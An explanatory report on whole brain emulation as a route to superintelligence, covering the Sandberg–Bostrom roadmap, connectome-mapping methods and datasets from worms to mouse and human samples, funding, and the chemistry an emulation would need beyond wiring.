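# Whole brain emulation as a route to superintelligence: brain mapping, timelines and coordination among emulated minds

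## What is whole brain emulation, and how could it lead to superintelligence?

Whole brain emulation, often called "uploading", is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model. If the copy were faithful enough, it would remember, reason and behave much as the original did. A running copy is an emulation, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em". No one has emulated a human brain or even a mouse brain, and so far whole-brain models exist only for worms, fish larvae and flies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the field's goals.

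Emulation is discussed as a route to superintelligence because anyone with enough hardware can copy a program, run it faster or change it, which isn't possible with a living brain. An emulated human would start with a human's abilities, and whether it became superintelligent would depend on how far copying, speed and alteration could extend them.

Brains process information mainly through neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically. A neuron that receives enough input fires a spike, a voltage pulse of about a millisecond that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where one neuron makes the next more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and neuroscientists think brains store much of what they learn by changing those strengths. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain or nervous system and the synapses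 between them. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number at some 140,000 for a fruit fly, about 70 million for a mouse and about 86 billion for a human. The human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one computer run programs written for another by reproducing what the other machine's processor and memory do, without modelling the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the word to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford the year before. In the roadmap's usage, an emulation mimics the causes inside a system at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation mimics the system's outward results.

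They also define simulation and emulation formally, treating the brain as a system whose state x changes step by step. The next state depends on the present state and the input I, so x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output depends on the state, so O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs and a matching initial state, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f under a one-to-one mapping between the two systems' states. The outputs then agree because the internal dynamics agree, not because G was chosen to make them agree.

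No model of a brain would strictly pass even the weaker test, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains produce meaningful states despite being noisy. A model whose errors were smaller than that noise would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original brain might have behaved. An emulation of a person would therefore say things the person could well have said, though it would not predict what the person actually says.

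Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns to reproduce the writer's style and opinions, often convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary holds far less information than the state of the writer's brain, so very many different brains could have produced the same pages.

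Simulation is not necessarily the weaker technology. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a lay companion to the report, counts today's language models as simulations and notes that they already surpass people at many cognitive tasks with nothing brain-like inside. However, these models do not reproduce a particular person.

To say when a model has crossed from simulation to emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation". Such a model must

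- cover approximately all the neurons in the brain;
- take its connections from an accurate connectome, down to single synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", simple units that add up their inputs and spike, with no internal shape;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

The threshold for "whole brain" differs even between versions of the report. The full report requires 90% of the neurons, while the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Meeting the minimum doesn't establish accuracy, which is measured separately against the living animal. The minimum also doesn't require the model to learn. Schons's own, stricter standard of a "biologically faithful" emulation adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several internal compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems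 and a virtual body. The ability to learn matters for superintelligence because an emulated scientist who couldn't form new memories would be of little use in research.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, modelling (they call it "translation") and running.

To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into manageable pieces and image all of them, keeping track of how fibres continue from one piece to the next. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide or less, and the workshop's participants settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The procedure destroys the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a living one looked harder.

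In the modelling step, software corrects distortions in the images and fills in lost data. It traces each neuron from image to image, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates the parameters that govern how each part behaves. Modellers then attach equations to the resulting database of parts. Running the model requires memory to hold its state, processors to update it and fast links between the processors. It also requires a simulated body or a robot, and an environment to act in.

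In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues keep much of this scheme but put more emphasis on recording living neurons. They treat it as a separate capability because nobody can yet reliably work out a brain's function from its structure alone.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that one can emulate a brain without understanding how its parts produce intelligence. An emulator would need a database with all the necessary low-level information about the brain, and the local rules that determine how its state changes from one moment to the next. Those rules must cover slow changes as well as fast ones, including how neurons and synapses change with experience. Suppose, to take their example, that the brain binds features into a single concept through synchronised rhythms, and that these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their networks. A correct model of those properties will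 produce the rhythms whether or not its builders knew to look for them.

They add, however, that researchers need some theory to know which data to collect, and some knowledge of higher-level behaviour to test what they have built. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, points out in the institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that researchers have the worm's complete wiring diagram but still have not managed to emulate its brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. This does not refute the hypothesis, which never assumed that a list of connections would be enough, but it suggests that emulation requires a lot of other information about the brain's parts.

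How long emulation will take depends on whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on the fine detail. A computer has this property, so one can reproduce it by tracking its bits without following the currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid does not, so predicting its large eddies requires tracking the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible unless the brain has scale separation at some level above the atom. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought the detail required lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to follow the states or positions of protein complexes.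 The physicist Richard Jones has argued that an emulation would have to go down to at least the molecular level, and that the project is therefore hopeless.

Philosophical argument will not settle this question. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed to answer it by building emulations, starting with an animal such as the worm and moving through insects or snails, mice and larger mammals to humans. One of their tests is to train an animal before scanning it, then see whether the emulation still gives the trained response.

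They also set out a ladder of success, since "it works" could mean several things.

| Level | What the researchers would have |
|---|---|
| 1 | A parts list and a complete high-resolution scan |
| 2 | A database that maps the scanned parts to parts of a model |
| 3 | A model with basic brain-like activity, such as waking or sleep states |
| 4 | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
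| 5 | Activity recognisably that of one individual, with most memories and skills |
| 6a | An emulation able to fill a human social role, such as a job |
| 6b | An emulation with conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | An emulation that is a continuation of the original person |

Researchers and philosophers dispute whether an emulation could reach the last two levels, being conscious and being the same person. The strategic questions depend mostly on how an emulation behaves. One that could do an engineer's job, for example, would affect an arms race in the same way whichever side is right.

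### From one emulation to superintelligence

Nick Bostrom returned to emulation in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field of interest. The online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists the five routes he considers: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. The number of routes is part of his argument, because if one is blocked another may be open.

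The main rival to emulation on this list is artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI, not copied from a brain, that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can. To build AGI, engineers have to find a design or training process that produces intelligence, whereas emulation copies a design that evolution has already found. A participant in the reading group compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology, where years of modest progress yield nothing until the lock opens and everything becomes available at once. That comparison seems to me too strong, because researchers would emulate worms and mice before people. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the opposite point, that emulations of simple animals would give society some warning. The two routes also overlap, since copying only a few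 of the brain's principles would produce an AI that might be very unlike a person. Partly for that reason, Bostrom thought AI fairly likely to arrive before emulation.

A successful human emulation would be no more than a human mind on a computer. There are three ways to get from there to intelligence beyond human level.

The simplest way to make an emulation more capable is to run it faster. An emulation at a hundred times human speed would do a year's thinking in under four days. Electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a later instalment of the same study guide. The speed an emulation could reach, though, depends on the hardware and on who pays for it. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, and a chemical reaction or a clinical trial would still take as long as it does now.

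Another way is to run many copies of an emulation. Training a surgeon or a physicist takes decades, but copying an emulation of one would require only hardware. Bostrom calls a large body of cooperating minds a collective superintelligence if its combined performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. He expects a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a shared goal, to avoid the conflicts of purpose that hamper human organisations. But extra copies help only when the work can be divided among them. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person, whereas one person working ten times as fast will find it ten times sooner. Copies of a single expert would also start with the same knowledge and habits of thought, so they would lack the variety that makes human teams productive.

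It is uncertain how much many extra minds would add, even in ordinary science. One reader of the study guide compared four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader concluded that extra scientists now add almost nothing. Others replied that earlier generations had made the easy discoveries, in which case extra scientists would still add a good deal. Nobody in the exchange had data that could show which explanation was right.

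The remaining way is to improve the mind itself, and only this gives a qualitatively better mind. The usual analogy is the gap between humans and other animals. No number of chimpanzees, however fast they thought, would prove a theorem. Bostrom suggests that the problems only such a mind could solve would have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could check separately, so a crowd could not solve them piece by piece.

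A team that had copied a brain by understanding only its parts would have little idea which parts to change to improve it. The team could easily edit a copy of the software without harming the original, but much of the work would be trial and error. Bostrom's answer is that the three forms of superintelligence can lead to one another, since fast or numerous minds could do the research that produces better ones. Speed and copying are therefore the likelier first steps, and better minds would follow if the research succeeds. It might not succeed soon, and 80,000 Hours notes that emulations could end up less intelligent than other forms of AI, which people might build anyway.

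If one party held enough of these gains, it could have a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all others. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that the lead required depends on the competition, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A party with this advantage could use it to create a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top level of the world. Countries could also form a singleton by agreement, without any of them having a lead. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives as examples a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a "transcending upload", an emulated person who becomes superintelligent through enhancement and then achieves world domination.

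## How is a connectome made, and which brains have been mapped?

Emulating a brain requires its connectome, among much else. Researchers have finished connectomes for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, but for mice and humans they have mapped only samples of about a cubic millimetre. Nearly all of these maps come from electron microscopy, which forms images with electrons instead of light. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish objects much less than 200 nanometres apart, and the thinnest axons are at most 50 nanometres wide.

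### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians first treat the brain with chemicals that lock its structure in place, then stain it with heavy metals such as osmium. The metal binds to cell membranes and deflects electrons, so the outlines of cells stand out in electron microscope images. The stain has to reach the middle of the sample evenly, which is hard in a large piece of tissue. A Harvard project summary in the US National Institutes of Health's grant records, *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), lists whole-brain staining among the tools that must improve before anyone can map a whole mouse brain.

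Slicing and imaging can come in either order, as Viren Jain of Google and Jeff Lichtman of Harvard explain in *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026), an overview of the field. In the "section then image" approach, a machine cuts the tissue into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and collects them on flexible tape. A lab then images them with either a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through each slice, or a scanning one, which detects electrons that scatter off its surface. In "image then section", a scanning microscope images the top of a solid block, the machine removes a thin layer, and the microscope images the newly exposed surface. Slices on tape can go to several microscopes at once, and a lab can image them again if something goes wrong, but they can also tear, fold or get lost. A block keeps its layers aligned, but the process destroys the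 tissue as it goes.

The newest map of a male fruit fly shows how long imaging takes. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, used the block method, with an ion beam to strip the surface away. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres, producing 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so at that rate the same seven machines would need about 6,600 years to image one. Groups working on mice therefore use faster instruments, including microscopes that scan with many electron beams in parallel.

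Software then aligns the images. Cutting and imaging slightly shift and stretch each layer, so the program matches features in neighbouring images and warps them until the fibres continue smoothly from one image to the next. A mistake at this stage can line up each half of a cut axon with part of a different fibre.

Segmentation assigns every voxel to a cell. In one common method, a neural network estimates how likely each pair of neighbouring voxels is to belong to the same cell, and a clustering program joins the likely pairs into segments. Berg and colleagues instead used a "flood-filling" network, which starts from a point inside a cell and repeatedly adds adjacent voxels that it predicts belong to that cell. Both kinds of network learn from images that people have traced by hand.

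Other networks detect synapses. In the male fly, they found 46 million sites where neurons send signals and 312 million sites that receive them. There are more receiving sites because one sending site in a fly usually faces several of them. About 18% of the detections were false (a precision of 0.82), and the networks missed about 19% of the real synapses (a recall of 0.81).

Finally, people proofread the segmentation. The software's two main mistakes are splitting one neuron into pieces and merging pieces of different neurons. Proofreaders inspect a neuron's three-dimensional shape, return to the raw images wherever it looks wrong, and join or cut segments. Berg and colleagues estimate that proofreading 166,691 neurons took 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

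Even a finished connectome has gaps. In the male fly, 94% of the sending sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 42% of the receiving sites do. Both ends lie on proofread neurons in 40.1% of the connections, a measure that Berg and colleagues suggest the field should adopt. The proofreaders checked every fragment with more than 100 connections, so the missing ends are presumably on small twigs that nobody has attached to their parent cells. Connected pairs of neurons in the map share about five synapses on average. Strong connections should therefore show up reliably, although they will look weaker than they are, and some weak ones will be missing. The map is "complete" in the sense that it has essentially all the neurons, but it would be a stretch to say that it meets the standard Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal emulation, an accurate connectome down to single synapses.

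### Why proofreading is the bottleneck

A lab can image and segment faster by buying more microscopes and computers, but proofreading gets faster only with more people or with software that makes fewer mistakes. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, put proofreading at more than 95% of the projected cost of a mouse connectome. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a rival method, so he has an interest in this claim, but he adapted the estimate from one by the Wellcome Trust. In the largest mouse dataset, proofreaders made over a million manual corrections to trace about 1,500 neurons comprehensively. At that rate, nearly 700 per neuron, the 70 million neurons of a whole mouse brain would need some 47 billion corrections.

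Mammalian neurons are harder to trace than a fly's mainly because they are longer and more branched. A fly's brain is the size of a poppy seed, so its neurons are short. A single mouse neuron may send an axon across the brain, with branches that total many centimetres. The extra length gives tracing software more chances to make errors, so software that gets most fly neurons right could still break a mouse neuron in dozens of places. Merges, where the software wrongly joins two neurons, do even more damage because each one adds a whole extra neuron to the first.

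Lost slices are a further problem, because an axon 50 nanometres wide that runs parallel to the cut may lie within only one or two slices, and if those are damaged, part of its path is gone. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) states that no one has successfully traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions. A mouse connectome would require tracing about 500 such volumes and joining them.

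Sven Dorkenwald, who led much of the work on the first adult fly connectome, says in the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2026) that a sample as small as a cubic millimetre of mouse brain contains mostly parts of cells, and that it is often hard to tell what kind of cell a part belongs to. He developed an AI tool that identifies cell fragments from their shape and contents.

Proofreaders of a fly connectome can also compare its neurons with those of other flies. Berg and colleagues could match 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in earlier maps, so a neuron with an unexpected branch stands out against its counterparts. Neurons in mouse cortex don't correspond one to one between animals. The problem would be worse for a human emulation, because the scan is supposed to preserve what makes one person's brain different from another's, and no second copy exists to check those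 differences against.

Software has improved a good deal since Payne's estimate. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that the latest AI methods had cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more. They think this brings the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of imaging and makes it economic to reconstruct whole cubic millimetres of mammalian brain. That is much more hopeful than Payne's 95%, but nobody has yet tested the methods on a volume anywhere near the size of a mouse brain. Dorkenwald still called proofreading a bottleneck a few months later. Even a community-wide effort would be too slow to correct a whole mouse brain by hand, so he plans to train AI to imitate the millions of corrections people have already made.

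### Expansion, X-rays and barcodes

Several groups are trying to get round these limits with different kinds of imaging. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water, stretching the tissue evenly until its structures are far enough apart for a light microscope to resolve. Payne and colleagues expanded mouse tissue fivefold in each direction and got an effective resolution of about 35 × 35 × 80 nanometres, enough to see axons and synapses. Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, and researchers can use them with fluorescent labels to see particular proteins that electron microscopy mostly leaves invisible.

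Expanding the tissue further gives finer detail. LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), published in 2025, combines expansion with light microscopy to show the wiring and selected molecules in the same piece of tissue. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, high-expansion protocols have reached about 20 nanometres in the plane of the image. That is coarser than the 5 nanometres the Oxford workshop settled on in 2007, but enough to trace all the neurons in samples of mouse cortex.

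Expansion has not yet combined fine detail with large scale. Other expansion systems have imaged entire mouse brains, orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopy could, but at a resolution too low for this kind of tracing. Expansion also leaves more to image, since swelling tissue fivefold in each direction multiplies its volume by 125.

X-rays penetrate much thicker pieces of tissue than electrons do, so a lab would need fewer cuts and lose less tissue at the cut edges. Some teams have imaged whole brains finely enough to see cells, using synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. Other teams have separately reached resolutions below 40 nanometres, fine enough to see single synapses, but only under specialised laboratory conditions. Jain and Lichtman mention a hybrid method in which short-wavelength light makes osmium-stained tissue give off electrons,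 which form the image. The method is fast and they consider it potentially promising, but it is at an early stage.

Protein barcoding is meant to make the tracing itself easier. Payne and colleagues compare ordinary tracing to following a subway map printed in black and white, where the lines can't be told apart after they cross. Their method, PRISM, in effect colours the lines. They made a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 distinguishable protein tags, and injected it into a mouse's brain. Each neuron was infected by a random selection of the viruses and filled with the corresponding tags. Since each tag is either present or absent, 18 tags allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 combinations, excluding the one with no tags. The team then expanded the tissue and read the tags over seven rounds of staining, imaging and washing.

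Most cells had between three and six tags, and 80% of the cell bodies in the sample had a unique combination. The software first uses these barcodes to help decide where one neuron ends and the next begins, which quadrupled the distance it could trace without an error. It then joins nearby fragments with similar barcodes, even across gaps where tissue is missing, which doubled the distance again.

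The eightfold gain is relative to the same tissue imaged in a single colour, so it doesn't show that PRISM traces neurons better than good electron microscopy does. The sample was small, a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and the barcodes didn't help trace neurons that the virus hadn't infected. The team estimates that it produced about 100,000 different barcodes in this brain. If they were spread over all 70 million neurons of a mouse, about 700 neurons would share each one, so the software would still have to use position and shape to tell them apart. Payne expects to increase the number of barcodes and the sample volume about tenfold every year.

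A more basic obstacle for human emulation is that barcodes have to be in the neurons before the brain is preserved. Anyone who wanted such a scan of their own brain would need to have it infected with gene-carrying viruses while alive. The other methods need only preserved tissue.

### The brains mapped so far

The table gives the main datasets at the level of single synapses.

| Brain | Neurons | Published | Share of the brain | Tracing |
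|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 302 | 1986 | Whole nervous system | Finished; about ten datasets now exist |
| Fruit fly larva | About 3,000 | 2023 | Whole brain | Finished |
| Adult female fly (FlyWire) | 139,255 | 2024 | Whole brain | Finished |
| Adult fly, Harvard and Princeton | About 160,000 | June 2026 | Brain and nerve cord | Finished |
| Adult male fly | About 166,700 | September 2026 | Brain and nerve cord | Finished |
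| Larval zebrafish | Roughly 100,000 | In progress | Whole brain imaged | Proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Mouse visual cortex | About 120,000 | April 2025 | 0.2% | About 1,500 neurons traced comprehensively |
| Human temporal cortex | About 16,000 | 2024 | 0.00007% | 104 neurons fully proofread |

The first worm connectome took a decade of manual work and combined data from more than one animal. In 2021 another group published eight worm connectomes after two years, which Jain and Lichtman count as a fortyfold speed-up. The worm datasets now cover both sexes and several stages of development, so researchers can see how the wiring varies between animals.

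FlyWire, the first connectome of an entire adult fly brain, was made from 21 million electron microscope images from Davi Bock's laboratory, then at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. A Princeton-led consortium of hundreds of scientists traced the neurons and found more than 50 million synapses. They used an online system, built by Dorkenwald and colleagues for the mouse project, that lets many people correct the same dataset at once. Citizen scientists helped, and paid proofreaders completed the remaining work.

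FlyWire covers a fly's brain but not its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings. A model of the brain alone therefore has no direct way to move a body. Two newer maps include both the brain and the nerve cord. One, from laboratories at Harvard, Boston Children's Hospital and Princeton, appeared in *Nature* on 10 June 2026, as Finch (2026) reports in *Scientists mapped a fruit fly’s 160,000 neurons*. It does not extend to the rest of the body, but the team used identifiable neurons and earlier literature to work out which neurons connect to many of the fly's limbs and sense organs, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026).

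The other is the male fly map by Janelia, Google, Cambridge and their partners, which appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Cell* in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It is the largest map of a whole brain, but the mouse sample has about twelve times its volume.

Maps of several flies also let researchers compare individuals. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, just under 5% of the neurons in the male's brain are absent in females or shaped differently in them, but those neurons make so many connections that 12% of the male brain's neurons show some difference in wiring. Cell type matching is also becoming more stable. When researchers linked FlyWire to an earlier map of half a fly's brain, they had to revise over 44% of the earlier map's cell types. Berg and colleagues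 had to revise the cell types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons.

The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete connectome. It is small and almost transparent, so researchers can record activity in most of its brain while it is alive and map the wiring afterwards. Several groups have imaged a whole larval brain in enough detail to see synapses, and others have reconstructed parts of the brainstem and spinal cord. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the full connectome to be finished soon. A year later Google Research still described its work on fish as ongoing.

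The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project led by the Allen Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton. It involved more than 150 researchers from 22 institutions, according to Princeton University (2025), and took more than seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. Before removing the tissue, the scientists recorded the activity of 76,000 cells in the mouse's visual cortex while it watched video clips. They could then match the recordings to the wiring of the same cells, which very few other datasets allow.

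The cubic millimetre contains some 200,000 cells, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, and about 120,000 of them are neurons. The software detected 523 million synapses. However, only a little over 1% of the neurons have been comprehensively proofread, so for most of them the synapse count is much more reliable than the assignment of each synapse to a neuron.

The human sample is about the same size but an even smaller part of its brain, roughly one part in 1.4 million. Harvard and Google mapped this piece of temporal cortex, which came from a woman with epilepsy, and the data take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Unexpected features included pairs of neurons with unusually strong connections and axons that form knots. For emulating a person, the map shows little more than that the imaging works on human tissue. Its 104 fully proofread neurons are about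 one in 800 million of those in a human brain, and even they are cut off at the edges of the sample.

The storage needed grows in proportion to the volume of brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain scanned at 10 nanometres would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, two to three thousand times as much. In recent work, compression has reduced storage needs by up to 128-fold.

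### Attempts to map a whole mouse brain

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses, and most current work is on parts of it. The NIH launched the main American programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, in 2023 and expected its first 11 grants to total $150 million over five years. The grants fund the development of methods that could later scale up.

Two of the projects each aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the size of the MICrONS sample and about 2% of the brain. One, at the Allen Institute, uses transmission electron microscopy. The other, a Harvard-led centre with partners at Princeton, Cambridge, the Allen Institute and Google, is targeting the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. The researchers expected to collect tens of petabytes of images by 2028. Google Research, which contributes computing and analysis without NIH money, compares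 this stage to the early years of the Human Genome Project, when scientists sequenced a small part of the genome while they refined their machines.

The Harvard project then lost its funding in spring 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled two grants to Harvard-led teams, together worth more than $4 million, as part of its wider dispute with the university. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that Harvard and Princeton were already building new microscopes, and that the teams looked for bridge funding and for another institution to take over the grant. FindATrial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps* lists a later NIH award number for the same centre, so the funding may have resumed, though a directory entry is weak evidence.

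The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress cut funding for the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, the parent of BRAIN CONNECTS, by 40% in 2024, and that a further 20% cut followed in March 2025. The NIH has nevertheless reissued its call for scalable mapping technologies, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* still describes an anticipated ten-year programme.

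Forecasts for a complete mouse connectome differ by up to a decade. In December 2024 Payne predicted that an optical one could be finished within five years. His pilot volume would have to grow about 50,000-fold. Growing tenfold every year, it would get there in just under five years, so the forecast assumes that E11 Bio meets its targets every year. Dorkenwald thinks 10 to 15 years is achievable with a lot of collaboration. His estimate seems safer to me because it leaves time to automate proofreading and to finish larger samples, which nobody has done yet.

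Some of the people best placed to map a whole mouse brain are choosing other work. Bock, now at the University of Vermont, has a $19 million project to give electron microscopy access to researchers who lack it. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), he would rather build a pipeline for many smaller, comparative studies than look for another "Mount Everest" to map. Biologists may well learn more from those studies, but they will not produce a map of a whole mammalian brain.

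## What must be known about a brain besides its wiring?

A connectome shows which neurons connect and where, but not what effect one neuron has on the next. In mammals, for example, the neurotransmitter glutamate usually excites the cell that receives it, while in the fly's brain it often inhibits that cell, because the receptors are different. Electron microscopy shows the synapse but not the type of receptor. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore behave quite differently.

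### What the images leave out

Modellers often describe a neuron with an equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. For a small patch of membrane it is

C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current arriving from synapses and neighbouring patches of membrane. Each term in the sum is the current through one kind of ion channel, a protein pore that lets particular ions through. The conductance gₖ depends on how many channels of that kind the patch has and how many are open, and Eₖ is the voltage at which their current stops. A connectome gives the neuron's shape, which largely determines C, and the places where input arrives, but it doesn't give the conductances.

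There are many conductances to find. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted at least 143 genes for voltage-gated channels and their relatives. They expected the variety of channels to be at least ten times greater, because cells combine and modify the resulting proteins. Measurements are scarce even for the worm. BAAIWorm, a detailed worm model from 2024, covers 136 neurons. Its builders checked five against electrical recordings and derived the properties of the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions.

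Some neurons also pass current directly to one another through gap junctions, tiny channels that join two cells. The 1986 worm connectome has about 600 gap junctions and about 5,000 chemical synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connectomes often miss some gap junctions, and propose a new worm scan fine enough to find them reliably.

Other signals bypass both synapses and gap junctions. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptides (small proteins) can spread through the fluid between cells and change how whole groups of neurons respond. The worm has 300 neurons and over 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 matching peptide-receptor pairs. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and expected biologists to discover about 50 more transmitters. They thought an emulation would probably have to model all these interactions, because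 neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, affect how fast axons conduct and how synapses change. Sandberg suspects that they do a sizeable amount of slow computation, but fewer researchers study them than study neurons. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation would need. Jeffrey Brown II, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what would be good enough.

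### The timescale argument

The computer scientist David Dalrymple, known as davidad, thinks an emulator could ignore most of a brain's chemistry. He gave his reasons in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue with Sandberg, the researcher Lisa Thiergart and the organiser, about a plan to upload humans before 2040. His starting point is an argument that he describes as standard:

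1. People react to things quickly.
2. Individual neurons must respond faster still.
3. In so short a time, chemicals cannot diffuse far, only across the tiny gap at a synapse.
4. Any signalling that does not happen at a synapse must therefore be electrical.
5. Electrical signalling needs a voltage difference, and brain tissue can have one only across a membrane.
6. The information processing behind thought therefore depends entirely on membranes and synapses.

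The third step relies on the fact that diffusion time grows with the square of distance. A molecule takes roughly x²/2D to diffuse a distance x, where D is its diffusion coefficient. If D is 500 square micrometres per second, a reasonable value for a small neurotransmitter, the molecule crosses a 20-nanometre gap in less than a microsecond. It takes 0.4 seconds to diffuse 20 micrometres and about 17 minutes to diffuse a millimetre.

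If the argument is right, an emulator can leave out gene regulation, chemical marks on DNA and the cell's internal scaffolding. It still needs far more than a connectome, because proteins in the membrane turn neurotransmitters into electrical signals and then shape those signals. Davidad expects at least dozens of these proteins to differ enough to matter. He also thinks the brain stores much of its memory in the relative densities of receptors at different synapses. He was about 70% confident that membrane proteins would block the plan, and about 30% confident that glia would.

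Davidad hopes to find a "Rosetta stone", his term for a way to infer a cell's chemistry from its shape. A lab would use expansion microscopy to label the proteins in samples from every brain area, then learn to predict their densities from each cell's type and the size of its synapses. If the predictions were good enough, the lab could scan the rest of the brain with X-rays, which are faster but can distinguish few labels. The task would be easier still if, as the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested, human neurons fall into a few hundred types that can be recognised by shape, and neurons of the same type behave alike. Davidad thinks this unlikely because learning changes the receptors at individual synapses.

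To test this, the lab would first have to label enough proteins. It could tag a few, wash the tags out and repeat with others, if the sample survives the washing. It could also join several fluorescent molecules into a single multicoloured tag, though davidad wasn't sure the chemistry would work.

The third step of the timescale argument also has exceptions. Simulations cited by Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that dopamine from a single release is detectable up to 20 micrometres away, with a half-life of about 100 milliseconds. In the worm, some neuropeptides trigger responses within seconds. Chemicals that spread beyond the synapse can therefore act during a single thought, although they could not carry a fast signal across the brain.

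### Slow thought and the problem of memory

The argument starts from quick reactions, but research takes much longer. In the comments on the dialogue, a reader called Tsvi objected that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes of thought, which may require synapses to change. If so, an emulation of the electrical circuitry alone might do what the person had already mastered but not work out anything new.

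Another commenter agreed and tried to distinguish what a brain can do without lasting changes from what it cannot. A person can imagine an upside-down purple tree and immediately answer questions about it by combining things their brain already stores. Learning a new field takes weeks, and each step builds on permanent changes made by earlier ones. An emulation of the physicist Edward Witten that could not change in this way would know a lot of string theory, but in the commenter's view it could not write groundbreaking papers as Witten does.

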